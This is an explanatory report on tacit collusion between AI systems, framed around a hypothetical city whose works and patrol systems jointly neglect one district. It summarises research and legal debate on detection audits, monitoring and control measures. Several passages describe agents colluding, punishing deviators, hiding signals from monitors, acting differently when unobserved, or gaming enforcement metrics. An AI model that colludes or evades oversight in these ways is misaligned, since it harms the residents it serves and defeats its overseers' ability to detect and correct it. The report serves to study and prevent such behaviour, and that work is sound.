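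Each generator's program set how steeply its bids rose with output. It received data on its own output and profit and the price at every node, but not on the other generators' bids. The programs used neural networks and trained for 100,000 rounds with a discount factor of 0.99. During training, the part of each program that evaluated its bids could use joint market information, which two departments that bought their systems separately would not normally have.

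Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the programs in 18 environments, with and without limits on the power lines, at three levels of demand and three degrees of difference in generators' costs. Prices were modestly above the competitive level without line limits and much higher with them, especially when demand was high and costs were similar. Line limits can let a generator charge more without anyone's cooperation, because customers at some nodes cannot get enough power from elsewhere.

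They then selected three cases for closer testing, all with line limits. In each, behaviour was stable, bids had not simply reached the maximum, and at least one generator could have gained in the short run by changing its bid alone. Two cases had low demand, with medium or high cost differences, and the third had medium demand and high cost differences.

In the punishment test, one generator maximised its immediate profit while the others continued to use their trained programs. In the low-demand case with high cost differences, the other three lowered their bids, which reduced the deviating generator's profit, and then returned towards their earlier bids. With medium cost differences, only two of the three reacted strongly, but that was enough to penalise the deviator. In the medium-demand case, there was no clear punishment, and the deviator kept its gain.

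For the second test, they retrained the programs with very little memory and a very low discount factor, expecting prices and profits to fall if the original behaviour was collusive. Bids did not fall consistently in any of the three cases. But when they repeated the forced deviation, the punishment seen in the low-demand cases had disappeared. They counted this as support for tacit collusion. It is reasonable evidence about punishment, but it is not the fall in prices and profits they had expected. Because they changed memory and the discount factor together, the test also can't show which of the two mattered.

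The third test was iterated best response. Starting from the trained bids, the generators repeatedly took turns switching to the bid that would maximise their immediate profit, given the others' current bids. In both low-demand cases, generators could gain at first, but profits then generally fell below their starting level. This pattern did not appear in the medium-demand case.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the two low-demand cases are consistent with tacit collusion, although line limits also helped keep prices high. They attribute the high price in the medium-demand case to line limits rather than collusion. They call their findings "an alarm bell" rather than conclusive. The original version of the network was designed so that strong collusive equilibria could arise, and they tested only the most suspicious cases, so finding two cases out of 18 is weak evidence of how often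 collusion would occur in real markets.

A similar mixture could occur in H. Residents have no other public works department to call, just as some electricity customers have no other supplier. Removing the systems' memory might end a punishment scheme but leave the neglect in place.

### Auditing past choices

An audit can also look for short-term gains that a system repeatedly passed up. Hartline and colleagues developed one for sellers that needs data from only one party, which would suit departments that can't share records. It estimates calibrated regret, the most that a seller could have gained on average by replacing each price it used with another:

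regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u(σ(pₜ)) − u(pₜ)].

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, and u is the profit a price would have earned in that round. The replacement rule σ might be "charge 9 whenever the seller charged 10". If regret shrinks towards zero, the seller is responding nearly as well as it can to the others' behaviour, and the audit treats it as non-collusive.

Hartline and colleagues show how collusion could escape a test of external regret, the weaker measure that considers only fixed prices. One seller recognises buyers who won't pay much, charges them 0.30, and charges everyone else 0.66 to match its rival. It has no external regret because it couldn't earn more by charging everyone the same price. But it would earn more by replacing every 0.66 with 0.60, and a test of calibrated regret detects this.

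In the mutual-restraint example, the works system scores 3 a month when it could have scored 4, so its regret is 1. With separate incentives or lock-in, the system has no regret, because making few repairs is its best choice each month. A department could therefore pass the audit while its system harmed H.

The records do not show what would have happened if the system had chosen differently. Hartline and colleagues' audit therefore requires the system to choose partly at random and record the probabilities. The result of an option chosen 5% of the time then counts 20 times. If scores have a maximum of 1, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

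2 ln(2k²/α) × (k/ε)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of options, α is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict, ε is the margin of error and π is the lowest probability of choosing any option. With two options, α at 5%, ε at 0.25 and π at 10%, the answer is about 79,000 rounds, or 215 years of daily decisions. Fewer might be enough in practice, and a city could pool many districts, but their results would not be independent.

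In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) drop the requirement to try every option. For an option the system never tried, their audit assumes the highest regret the data allow. This lets more of the competitive programs pass but still needs a great deal of data, and they consider the method best suited to online markets with frequent transactions. The audit also assesses one history of decisions, not the program itself, so a program that flipped a coin to decide whether to collude would pass if the coin came up "no".

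They also found that Q-learning sellers with high prices could pass the audit if the auditor accepted that their costs might be much higher than they really were. A works department could similarly make neglect look efficient by exaggerating how long repairs take in H.

Regret is a less suitable standard for public agencies than for sellers. A works system that spent a month preventing sewer failures would show regret if its score counted only the requests closed that month. A system may pass up a short-term gain because it is colluding or because it is planning well, so an auditor would have to find out what the system gained later and who was made worse off.

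### Measuring coordination in language-model agents

Statistical measures can show whether a group's behaviour depends on its members jointly. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) distinguishes redundant information, which several parts each provide, from synergistic information, which only the parts together provide. If crew hours and patrol hours both follow one population table, an observer can infer the table's figures from either, so the information is redundant. But if complaints rise only when exactly one department has cut its hours, then to predict complaints an observer has to know what both departments did.

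Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested for synergy in groups of ten agents that could not communicate. Each agent guessed a number, and the group tried to make the sum match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One of his measures is

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess after adjusting for its equal share of the target, and I is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive result means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up.

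Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One method mixed up the agents' identities. Another shifted their guesses in time, which preserved each agent's habits but disrupted its alignment with the others. Across 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, he found strong overall evidence of synergy. But only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. A city has only one pair of systems and one history, so it could easily miss coordination that would be visible across hundreds of runs.

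The prompts affected how the agents coordinated. Some groups received only the instructions for the game, some also received personas, and some received personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The agents' behaviour reliably settled into a stable, jointly predictable pattern only in the last condition. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

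These measures have serious limits for detecting tacit collusion. If both systems neglect H every month, their decisions do not vary, so the measure is zero regardless of how the pattern arose. Redundancy can also make the score negative even when there is synergy, so a common cause could hide coordination. Riedl and Rosas add that there are several competing ways to calculate redundancy and that the full calculation becomes intractable with six or more variables. Synergy also does not imply harm, since coordination was the goal of Riedl's game.

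### Simulating both systems before deployment

A city could run these tests in a simulation before either system affected a resident. It could repeat the four-group experiment thousands of times, freeze one system, force deviations and erase memory. It should use copies trained separately, because training them together might teach them the pattern the city is looking for. The copies also need time to adapt to each other. Luo and colleagues found that two separately trained Q-learning programs could earn less than the competitive profit when they competed without adapting, so a short test might find no collusion between programs that would learn it later.

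The results would depend heavily on how the simulated residents are assumed to behave. If patrols never affected service requests in the simulation, mutual restraint could not occur. In the earlier two-equation model, reversing the sign of one cross-effect turned growing disparities into shrinking ones. The evidence does not show which sign is right, so the city would have to test both.

Hartline and colleagues point out that testers can simulate only a small share of the situations a pricing program might face, and that real situations may differ from the simulated ones. A developer could also hide the conditions that trigger collusion, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' true emissions from official tests.

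False alarms are another problem if tacit collusion is rare. Suppose that one pair of systems in 100 colludes, and that a test detects 90% of colluding pairs but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Only about 15% of flagged pairs would be colluding. The city would do better to follow a flag with a freezing or deviation test on the real systems than to treat the flag as proof.

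## Measures that could prevent it

The right measure depends on how the harm arises. Erasing the patrol system's memory, for example, would not correct a population table that undercounts H. Most of the measures below come from models or simulated markets, and no city appears to have tried them on two interacting systems.

### Weakening cross-effects

Discarding some officer-discovered incidents, as Ensign and colleagues proposed for a single patrol system, could also help when two systems interact. In the earlier two-equation model, each system carried over 80% of its own error and both cross-effects were 0.25. The product of the cross-effects, 0.0625, exceeded the threshold of 0.04, so the disparity grew without limit. If correcting the police data lowers the patrol system's carry-over to 60%, the threshold rises to 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. A single disturbance then dies out, even though the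 works department has changed nothing.

If under-reporting and old crime maps kept adding one hour to each disparity in every round, H would still end up with about 26 patrol hours too many and 37 crew hours too few. Without cross-effects, the figures would be 2.5 and 5. The works department would therefore need a correction of its own. It could use duplicate reports to estimate how long problems go unreported in each district, or inspect streets chosen at random. Inspections cost more, but their results don't depend on who calls the city.

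Changing how the agencies score their systems would weaken the incentive to neglect H. In the earlier example, the works system's score rose when heavy policing halved the requests from H, because crews did more quick jobs elsewhere. If the department credited each repair with the time such a job normally takes, the crews would earn 100 hours of credit whether or not requests from H fell, so the drop in requests would neither raise nor lower the system's score. To reward the system for finding unreported faults, the department would have to count the faults left on the streets. The police could similarly score the patrol system on how many residents say they have been victims of crime.

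Such scores are slower and noisier than counts of activity. If a survey of 100 people in H found that 10% had been victims, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, which is too wide to guide monthly decisions.

The city could also limit the disparity that the systems produce together, and staff could move hours back to any district that exceeded the limit. In the four-group experiment described earlier, each system alone would have met a limit of 5 extra faults per kilometre, but the two together would have exceeded it.

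A joint limit works whatever the cause. It would also make mutual restraint less rewarding, because neither system could benefit from neglecting H for long. But the council would have to decide how to weigh unwanted patrols against missing repairs, and which department should give way first. Crews might also meet the limit by fixing only the easiest faults in H.

### Removing a common cause

The departments need to know which data, models or vendors they share before they can vary them. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations may rely on the same commercial models by accident, and that none can see what the others use unless an agreement requires disclosure.

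Using different models loses economies of scale. The city would pay for two contracts, two audits and two sets of trained staff, and one department might have to accept a worse model. The fraud example has 100,000 honest residents and an error correlation of 0.5. If one agency switches to an independent model that wrongly flags 12% of these residents instead of 10%, the number flagged by both agencies falls from 5,500 to 1,200, but the number flagged at least once rises from 14,500 to 20,800. The change is worthwhile only if being flagged twice is much worse than being flagged once.

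Agencies should also stop treating one another's risk labels as facts, because a label's meaning can change when another agency uses it. Reid and colleagues note that even when two organisations exchange data on a standard form, a field such as "authorised" can mean different things to each. They recommend shared definitions and, to trace malicious instructions, tagging each piece of data with its origin and keeping the tag through every later step.

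With the same tags on risk labels, an official could see that two fraud flags came from the same register and avoid counting them as independent evidence. The city could also give labels an expiry date and require officials to examine the underlying evidence before acting. This would take staff time, and hurried officials might approve the labels anyway.

### Making mutual restraint harder to learn

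Some learning rules can't sustain mutual restraint, including the domination-avoiding learners that Nisan and Zerah studied and programs that consider only the current round. But a public works department's system that plans only a week ahead might also ignore a slowly failing sewer. The department could use one program for long-term maintenance and a short-term one to divide routine repairs among districts.

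Limiting memory would weaken punishment but not spontaneous coupling, and it would also remove information about seasons and recurring faults.

Another option is to delay each system's observations. In the mutual-restraint example, the pattern lasts only if δⁿ is at least 1/2, where n is the delay in months. With δ at 0.9, δⁿ is 0.53 at six months and 0.48 at seven, so the delay would have to be at least seven months to break the pattern. Hiding the crew schedule from the policing system would not be enough, because repairs also change what officers record. Delaying all of that system's data from H would also delay its response to a real rise in crime.

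Hiding information can also prevent useful cooperation, such as promptly telling a repair crew about a broken street light that an officer has reported. Reid and colleagues recommend "structured handoffs", in which agents exchange information through fixed forms instead of free text. A form with the lamp's location, the fault and the date could go straight to a dispatcher without giving either learning system access to the other's totals. The agencies could still coordinate some repairs, but their systems could not plan larger jobs together.

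### Training systems not to retaliate

Sivachandran and Paleja developed a method called CURB, which changes how Q-learning programs are rewarded during training. It subtracts a penalty when a program's behaviour depends on whether the other party has just deviated:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × distance.

The distance is the total variation distance described earlier, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A program that behaves the same way after cooperation as it does after deviation has a distance of zero and receives no penalty.

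This could still leave two programs each charging high prices regardless of what the other does. CURB therefore also trains a program on invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and goes unpunished. These raise the program's estimate of what undercutting would earn, so it is more likely to try undercutting.

In Calvano's market, programs trained without CURB earned 88% of the possible extra profit. Setting λ to 0.05 made little difference, 0.1 partly reduced collusion, and 0.2 or 0.5 cut the figure to below 1%. With λ at 0.2, the penalty alone partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone had almost no effect. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring collusion close to zero. CURB also substantially reduced collusion between programs that used neural networks, and it worked when firms chose quantities instead of prices. When firms chose quantities, giving programs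 noisy information about their rivals only partly reduced collusion.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with two parties and a large enough λ, training can't settle on cooperation sustained by punishment. The proof doesn't guarantee competitive prices. It requires λ to exceed

(highest score − lowest score) / (ε − 2α),

where ε is the minimum distance that a working punishment scheme must produce and α is the error rate in labelling deviations. In the mutual-restraint example, scores range from 1 to 4 and ε is 0.3, so λ would have to exceed 10 with perfect labels and 30 with a 10% error rate. With λ at 10, a system with a distance of 0.6 would lose 6 points a month, more than the highest score it could earn. The experiments suggest that smaller penalties may be enough, but the proof doesn't cover them.

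Designers choose what counts as a deviation, so they can target only harmful coordination. The city might count extra repairs in H as a deviation and leave the patrol system free to respond to festivals or floods. Even then, the penalty would discourage the patrol system from moving officers for the good reason that repairs had made a street safer. CURB would also not help if separate incentives led both systems to neglect H, because neither system's neglect would depend on the other's behaviour.

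### Do the departments have an agreement?

Many of these measures require two departments to act together. The framework by Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute in Australia, is meant to show who can act when AI agents belong to different organisations. It was published in August 2026 and defines three tiers by the common rules that bind any two interacting agents:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can impose any control itself.
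- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and follow an agreed set of rules.
- In an open environment, no central authority sets the rules. Each organisation can restrict its own agents, treat others as untrusted and adopt voluntary standards.

Each tier's risks carry over to the next, where any one organisation can control less. In this framework, an "organisation" can be a division or even a team, so the works and police departments could count as two. If the mayor's office governed both systems, the city would be in the first tier. A binding agreement between the departments would put it in the second. With neither, the two systems are in some ways closer to agents on the open internet, although they serve the same city and the mayor has the authority to change the arrangement.

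Reid and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as coordination that agents discover while running, that advances their individual goals, and that the shared agreement prohibits. By this definition, neglecting H would be collusion only if the departments had agreed to forbid it. Agencies do make agreements about shared systems. Dutch public bodies, for example, formed alliances to use SyRI, but those alliances existed to pool records. A city would probably have to write new rules about what its systems may do together.

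A ban on "coordination" would be a poor rule because it could forbid crews from responding to police reports of broken lights. The departments could instead prohibit an outcome, such as exceeding the joint limit on disparity for three consecutive months. This rule would cover neglect from any cause, so a breach alone would not show tacit collusion.

The framework assigns controls against collusion to three levels. Each organisation monitors its own agents' messages, reasoning and other outputs, and tests whether the agents behave differently when told that nobody is watching. The agreement between the organisations requires them to share monitoring data and makes these controls compulsory, because an organisation that benefits from collusion has little reason to adopt them voluntarily. The operator of the shared infrastructure looks for synchronised behaviour across all the agents and can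 pause them automatically.

Controls within each organisation work best against explicit collusion and "steganographic" collusion, in which agents hide signals in their word choice or the timing of their actions. A scheduling program that assigns patrols may have no messages or written reasoning to inspect. The city would depend mainly on shared monitoring to guard against tacit collusion between such programs, and this monitoring can detect correlations but not their causes. Staff would have to assign crews and officers while the programs were paused, because a city can't suspend repairs or policing.

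Reid and colleagues also warn against using the signals that monitors look for as training targets, because agents might learn less visible ways to collude. Their framework covers language-model agents, and they don't claim it applies to other kinds of AI.

### Written rules and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules work better when someone enforces them. In their simulated market, two firms run by language models each chose how much of two products to make. They modelled the experiment on the one by Lin and colleagues in which firms divided the market without communicating. The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three of the six pairings both firms used the same model, and in the other three they used different ones. The researchers ran the simulation 90 times under each of three sets of rules.

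In the first set of runs, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts prohibited it. In the third, a "governance graph" listed a firm's possible legal states and the events that would move it between them. A firm began as active and could receive a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Every firm saw the rules and its current status in each round.

A program without a language model enforced the graph. It checked whether firms changed output together, differed unusually little from one another, specialised in one product, or dominated a product. When these signals crossed fixed thresholds, it opened a case. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms could reduce a penalty with credits earned by changing their behaviour for two rounds. The program recorded every step in a log that nobody could alter.

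Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the firms' specialisation and the market's concentration with the competitive outcome.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

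The written prohibition made little difference overall. It lowered the average score for pairs of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score for all six pairings. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so buying models from different companies would not have reliably prevented collusion.

The program enforced the rules often, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs. Every run still showed at least mild signs of collusion.

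It is also doubtful how much customers would have gained. The enforcement program penalised specialisation and concentration, the same two measures used to score collusion, so firms might have learned to satisfy both while continuing to collude in other ways. Total profit fell by about 16%, but fines may explain part of the fall. The firms also received regular advice on how to recover from a penalty, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from the fines.

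The idea behind the penalties is that they deter collusion if

pS ≥ G,

where p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of the penalty, and G is the gain from collusion per round. In the mutual-restraint example, each system gains one point a month compared with ordinary service. If the city had a 10% chance of catching the pattern each month, the penalty would have to cost at least 10 points.

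The penalty should reduce the system's score instead of the department's budget, since a budget cut would worsen services for residents. Neither penalty would change the behavior of a predictor that staff retrain once a year to fit past records. Suspending a system could still help, because staff would then make the decisions themselves.

### Borrowing from human institutions

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the tools people use against collusion into five groups and proposes versions of them for AI agents.

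| Tool | Human examples | Versions for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, prison, bans from bidding | Lower rewards, fewer permissions, exclusion |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first to confess | Rewards for agents that break or report a pattern |
| Monitoring and auditing | Checks for suspicious bids | Activity logs, overseer agents, random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids, new competitors | Delayed feedback, varied agents, changing partners |
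| Governance | Independent monitors, staff rotation | Outside reviews, staged deployment, shutdown powers |

Sanctions are hard to assign because it is difficult to establish which agent or training decision caused a joint result. A joint limit would partly avoid this problem, since staff could restore service in H before deciding who was at fault. Idowu and colleagues also warn that a developer could escape a sanction by slightly modifying a penalised agent and presenting it as new. A city could prevent this by applying the sanction to the department's use of any version of such a system.

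Leniency works in human cartels because members can gain by confessing first. The truck maker MAN avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel. An AI system may not represent its behaviour as collusion, so it may have nothing to confess. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's proposal to reward a change in behaviour instead. The first seller to cut its price is guaranteed revenue if its rivals then punish it.

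This could be adapted to the mutual-restraint example. With δ at 0.9, keeping to the pattern is worth 30 points and breaking it is worth 22. If the city guaranteed that the first system to restore ordinary service in H would score at least 3 points in every later month, breaking the pattern would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 3/(1 − 0.9), or 31 points. The guarantee need not cost money, because the points exist only in the system's training. But Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might learn to take turns colluding and collecting the reward. Protecting human whistleblowers would be simpler, and a dispatcher may notice a pattern that neither system can report.

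Monitoring is promising because agencies already record where their staff go, although they would still need a benchmark to compare those records against. Random audits would help if a system had learned to behave well only when it expected scrutiny.

Some kinds of market design make little sense for a city. When a fourth mobile operator entered the French market, the three existing ones introduced cheaper brands that they had previously avoided, but a city can't bring in a second police department to compete with the first. Restricting information is more practical. European regulators stopped container shipping companies from announcing non-binding plans for future prices, and a city could likewise stop each department from publishing advance schedules for its system, although this would make joint work harder to plan.

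The governance tools are the easiest to apply to public agencies, because they don't depend on the systems competing for customers. An independent team could set the thresholds for investigation, so that the people who tune a system for performance don't also judge it. Departments could start in a few districts, expand only after joint tests, and keep enough trained dispatchers to take over if they had to shut a system down. Periodically retraining the systems might disrupt an established pattern, but it would not be a lasting remedy, because Calvano's programs recovered much of their collusion after changing partners.

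Idowu and colleagues propose ways to carry these tools over but don't test the full set together. The tools can also interfere with one another. Limiting communication, for example, could make it harder for an agent to report collusion.

### The cost of a joint overseer

A joint limit, shared monitoring and enforced rules all require someone to examine both departments' data. District totals can hide the neglect of a single street, but totals for areas small enough to reveal that neglect can also expose people. If the police recorded one domestic violence call on a short street in a given week, neighbours might identify the household.

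Reid and colleagues describe a less centralised arrangement in which each organisation keeps and signs its own logs, and shared identifiers let investigators combine them after an incident. A signature shows that the organisation vouched for the record but doesn't prove that the record is true. They also cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

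An overseer with the power to move crews and officers could also become a new common cause of error. If it relied on the population table that undercounts H, it could direct both departments to assign too few hours there, even if their own systems had used accurate figures. The city would therefore need to check the overseer's decisions against street inspections, as it would for the systems beneath it.

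## Which laws apply and who is responsible

The works and police departments could adopt most of these measures voluntarily. If they did not, the residents of H would need a law that covers harm done by two systems together, and someone to hold responsible. Competition law deals most directly with collusion, but it is poorly suited to public agencies.

### Why competition law is a poor fit

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The requirement of an agreement was central to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip had adopted the same price-recommendation software over about ten years, and guests sued because they believed it had raised room prices. According to the vendor's marketing, hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. The court upheld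 the dismissal of the case.

By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves, so only the separate contracts between the vendor and each hotel remained at issue. The court found that none of these contracts restrained competition in room rentals, and that it had no way under antitrust law to judge independent contracts "in the aggregate". It added that firms don't violate Section 1 merely by watching one another and acting alike. The invented city also bought its systems under separate contracts, so a judge who reasoned this way could find nothing wrong with either contract and never consider their combined effect.

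In its ruling, the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if a vendor shared each hotel's confidential data with the others, and it did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by letting someone else set its prices. The American Antitrust Institute, in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, argued that the judges had wrongly exempted shared pricing software from scrutiny. The Supreme Court declined to review the case.

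British law has a similar gap. *AI and collusion* (2026), a statement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains that the main prohibition applies only to an agreement or "concerted practice" between undertakings. An undertaking is, roughly, a body engaged in economic activity, and courts generally don't count policing as one. US antitrust law exempts many actions that cities take under state policy. It also generally treats the parts of one organisation as unable to conspire with each other, and the two departments in the invented city belong to the same city government.

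The law firm Steptoe describes a commercial case that is closer to agencies neglecting a district. Competing firms that use the same forecasting tool might each withdraw from areas where their rivals are concentrated, and so divide up a territory without discussing it. But based on the decisions so far, Steptoe sees a legal risk mainly where the tool uses the competitors' confidential data.

Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that US law already covers tacit collusion by algorithms. In Sethi's view, courts have tolerated tacit collusion between people for two practical reasons: similar prices don't prove coordination, and a court could stop it only by setting prices itself or restricting public information about them. Algorithms remove both obstacles, because experts can test a program and a court can order a firm to stop using its collusive features. For programs that learn,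 Sethi proposes running them in a simulated market to see whether they regularly learn to use rewards and punishments.

This argument challenges how most courts and scholars read the law, and it understates how hard collusion is to prove. The market experiments showed that a program can behave differently with a new opponent, and that what looks like punishment may not be. The point about remedies is more useful for a city. A judge who would hesitate to decide how many crew hours district H deserves might still order a department to stop rewarding its system for neglecting the district.

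The UK's market investigations offer another model. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says it may be able to use them to remedy coordination without showing that firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. The power currently concerns competition in markets, but an investigator with a similar power over public services could start from the condition of H's streets and work back to the systems that affected them.

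Competition law could still protect the city as a customer. If two vendors' bidding programs colluded, as in Tai's simulated auctions, the city would pay too much. The CMA is developing AI tools to detect bid rigging in public procurement.

### Certifying agents before they make decisions

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring firms to certify reasoning agents before using them for market decisions. These agents are language models that write out their thinking before they answer. The certification test would measure the prices and profits an agent produces in a simulated market, because neither the firm's instructions nor the agent's written reasoning reliably shows whether it will collude.

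The paper answers several objections besides the one about simple games:

- Managers may lawfully watch their rivals' prices and respond, so a stricter rule for software could seem unfair. The reply is that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain and courts find it hard to identify, not because it is harmless. AI agents may sustain it easily.
- Courts could adapt existing law by relying on economic evidence of harm. But prices can be high for innocent reasons, so enforcement based only on outcomes would punish some lawful firms and miss some collusion.
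- Competition between AI vendors might discourage harmful agents. The reply is that firms want agents that raise their profits.
- Certification may be premature, and monitoring after deployment might be enough. But monitoring requires violations that a regulator can recognise.

The paper's results show that the choice of measure matters. Agents told to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average, compared with a competitive price of $1.47, and captured 44% of the possible extra profit. When the researchers also told them to avoid collusion, the price rose to $1.90 but their share of the extra profit fell to 19%. The margin of error on that share was 28 percentage points, so these agents may simply have been pricing badly. They could pass a test that checked only profits, which is why the proposal also requires prices near the competitive level.

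Certifiers would keep their test cases off the public internet and change them often. They would test each agent against copies of itself and against collusive and competitive opponents. A certificate would cover a fixed set of instructions, and further training or changes to the instructions would void it.

Testing against varied opponents would suit a city well, because the works department could test its agent with many possible patrol systems even before the police had chosen one. But the city has no equivalent of the competitive price, so the council would have to set a pass mark, such as the joint limit on disparity. A system that retrains every month would need either a new certificate each month or one that covered the retraining process. The proposal also concerns reasoning agents, whereas most systems that cities have described are simpler.

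### Equality and administrative law

The law that binds public agencies doesn't require a market or an agreement. In 1971, a US federal appeals court ruled for Black residents of Shaw, Mississippi, who had used statistics to show that the town gave their neighbourhoods fewer paved streets, sewers and street lights. If most residents of H belonged to a racial minority, that reasoning would help their case. But in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that unequal effects alone don't violate the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Claimants must also show a discriminatory purpose, which nobody in the invented city had.

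Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to equality when they carry out their functions, whatever their intentions. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check properly whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. But each authority has to consider its own functions, and poverty is not a protected characteristic under the act.

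Administrative law lets courts overturn decisions that are irrational or that ignore something the law required the agency to consider. Each month's crew schedule might look like a sensible response to that month's requests, so the residents would have to persuade a court that the works department should also have considered how the patrol system was affecting those requests. In the SyRI case, the Dutch court objected to separate checks, which would help the residents, though that case concerned a deliberately combined dataset.

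### Duties to assess or register a system

Before a public body uses certain high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires it to assess how they could affect fundamental rights. The body must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow and how people will oversee the system. Each assessment concerns the use of one system. A department could describe another agency's system as part of the context, but the Act does not expressly require it to estimate the systems' joint effect.

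The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept these assessments but delayed obligations for many of the systems concerned until 2 December 2027, according to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. A city that installed a covered system in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years to comply, unless it significantly changed the system's design.

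The Omnibus also lets a public body refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material. EDRi worries that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection risks. Such an assessment could miss the neglect of H, because the works department could handle every resident's data correctly and still leave the district dark.

Annex III, the high-risk list, may not cover either system. The relevant part includes tools that decide who is eligible for public benefits and tools that police use to assess individuals. A program that divides repair hours among districts doesn't clearly belong there, nor does a patrol system that scores places instead of people.

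The AI Act requires public authorities to register their use of many high-risk systems in an EU database. This could help an auditor discover that two agencies use AI in the same city. But each entry describes one system, and law-enforcement entries go in a section the public can't see.

Other governments' rules also work system by system:

- In the United States, guidance that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 tells federal agencies to test each high-impact use and assess its effects before deployment. It doesn't bind cities.
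- Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they put an automated decision system into use. The answers produce an impact level from I to IV, and higher levels bring stricter requirements.
- The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has central government departments and some of their agencies publish a record of each significant tool. A record tells readers what a tool does, but its main purpose is disclosure, not testing. City councils can use the standard but don't have to.

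The works and police departments could complete every one of these forms truthfully without mentioning the effect of one system on the other.

### The bind over data

European data protection law generally stops agencies from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. This limit protects residents from deliberate data linking of the kind SyRI carried out. Someone who reports a broken street light shouldn't have to wonder whether the city will pass their name to the police. But the same limit can also prevent anyone from seeing what two agencies are doing to the same person.

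Area totals avoid the problem for H, but they don't help when the harm falls on individuals. In the earlier fraud example, neither agency's error rate showed how many honest residents both agencies had wrongly flagged. Someone would have to match the two lists to find out.

An independent body could match the agencies' records using codes instead of names, publish only the size of the overlap, and then delete the matched file. A law permitting this would have to forbid anyone from restoring the names afterwards, as was allowed under SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system. The matching would still create some risk, because a later government could repeal the ban.

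The Omnibus creates a narrower version of the same problem. It lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when no other data would do. It also mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in a feedback loop. But no other party may receive or access the sensitive data. Each department could check its own system for ethnic bias, but under this provision the departments could not pool those records to see whether the same people received both too few repairs and too many patrols. They could still compare anonymous totals.

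National bodies that enforce fundamental rights can now obtain AI Act documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Where necessary, the authority must request the documentation from a system's provider or user. An equality body could in principle compare the files on two agencies' systems. If neither file covered how the systems interact, the equality body would still need someone to test them together.

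### Who could answer for the neglect of H

*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a hypothetical city that runs traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budgets through one AI platform. Investment drifts towards successful neighbourhoods, and patrols concentrate where police have recorded more incidents. Every decision follows from the platform's objectives, but no single official can fully explain how the platform resolved the trade-offs. Santoro concludes that officials should be accountable for the limits and objectives they set in advance, because someone who reviews the results has little influence over them.

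In that city, somebody authorised the whole platform, but in the running example nobody authorised the combination of the works and patrol systems. The first difficulty is therefore deciding how much of the harm to attribute to each system.

In the invented four-group experiment, the works system alone added 2 faults per kilometre in poor neighbourhoods, the patrol system alone added 3, and the two together added 12. Removing the works system would therefore prevent 9 of the 12, and removing the patrol system would prevent 10. If each department were held responsible for every fault it could have prevented by switching off its system, the two would answer for 19 faults per kilometre, although only 12 occurred.

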